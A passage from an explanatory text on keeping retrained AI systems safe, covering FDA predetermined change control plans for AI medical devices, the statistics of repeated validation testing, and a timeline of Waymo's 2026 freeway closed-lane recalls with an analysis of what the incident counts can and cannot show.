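Makers of medical devices face similar risks whenever they retrain a model. In the United States, they normally need a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application.

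In its guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommends that a manufacturer's predetermined change control plan describe each intended change, explain how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release the new version, and assess the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect.

Suppose a network detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it for new scanners and release a new version only if it detects at least 90% of the collapsed lungs in the test images from every type of scanner. Using the network to detect tumours would change the device's purpose, so the manufacturer would need to submit a new application.

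The plan makes approval quicker, but each new version still needs its own evidence. Repeated attempts can weaken that evidence. If each inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing the test, and the manufacturer independently tests 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The manufacturer should therefore limit the number of attempts or confirm the result on new pictures. A plan also covers only effects that someone has thought to test. A similar plan for Waymo's prediction software would have caught the school-bus problem only if the tests had included cars waiting behind stopped school buses.

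### Waymo's freeway recalls

In 2026 Waymo issued two recalls because its cars kept entering closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's account of the first, which covered 3,871 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports the incidents that led to the second.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
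| 11 and 19 April | In six events, cars drive past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix |
| From 20 April | Waymo reviews the events and restricts freeway driving until it has improved the response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall |
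| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software, and freeway driving starts again on 25 June |
| 1 October to early November | Cars are involved in eight more closed-lane incidents, and soon afterwards in another three |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files the second recall, for 4,488 vehicles, with no remedy yet |

Waymo restricted its cars within a day of the largest groups of incidents, so its monitoring worked. Deciding when the cars were ready to return was harder. Its April measures did not prevent the May incidents. The June update made cars better at recognising construction zones, gave those zones more weight against other freeway hazards and made cars slow down when they might be in one, but similar incidents recurred in the autumn.

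The filings describe 13 entries before the update and 11 incidents after it, with each count covering less than six weeks. These counts suggest that the update achieved little, but they are not enough to prove it. The fleet may have encountered more closures in the autumn, and the seven cars on 18 May might have made the same mistake at the same cones, which would make them closer to one observation than to seven. A fair comparison needs the number of different closures the cars encountered in each period and the share they entered.

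Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the closed-lane events behind the second recall caused no collisions or injuries. But even if none of the 24 entries had ended in a collision, that record would be as weak a guide to the risk as 24 successful Shuttle flights were. At best, it would rule out a collision risk above about one in eight per entry. California acted without waiting for a worker to be hit.

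According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the restriction will stay until Waymo shows the state that it has taken effective corrective action. If its cars handled 300 representative closures without entering one, Waymo could claim with 95% confidence that they enter fewer than 1% of closures. That may not be good enough, because at a rate of 1%, a fleet that encountered 1,000 closures a week would still drive into ten of them.
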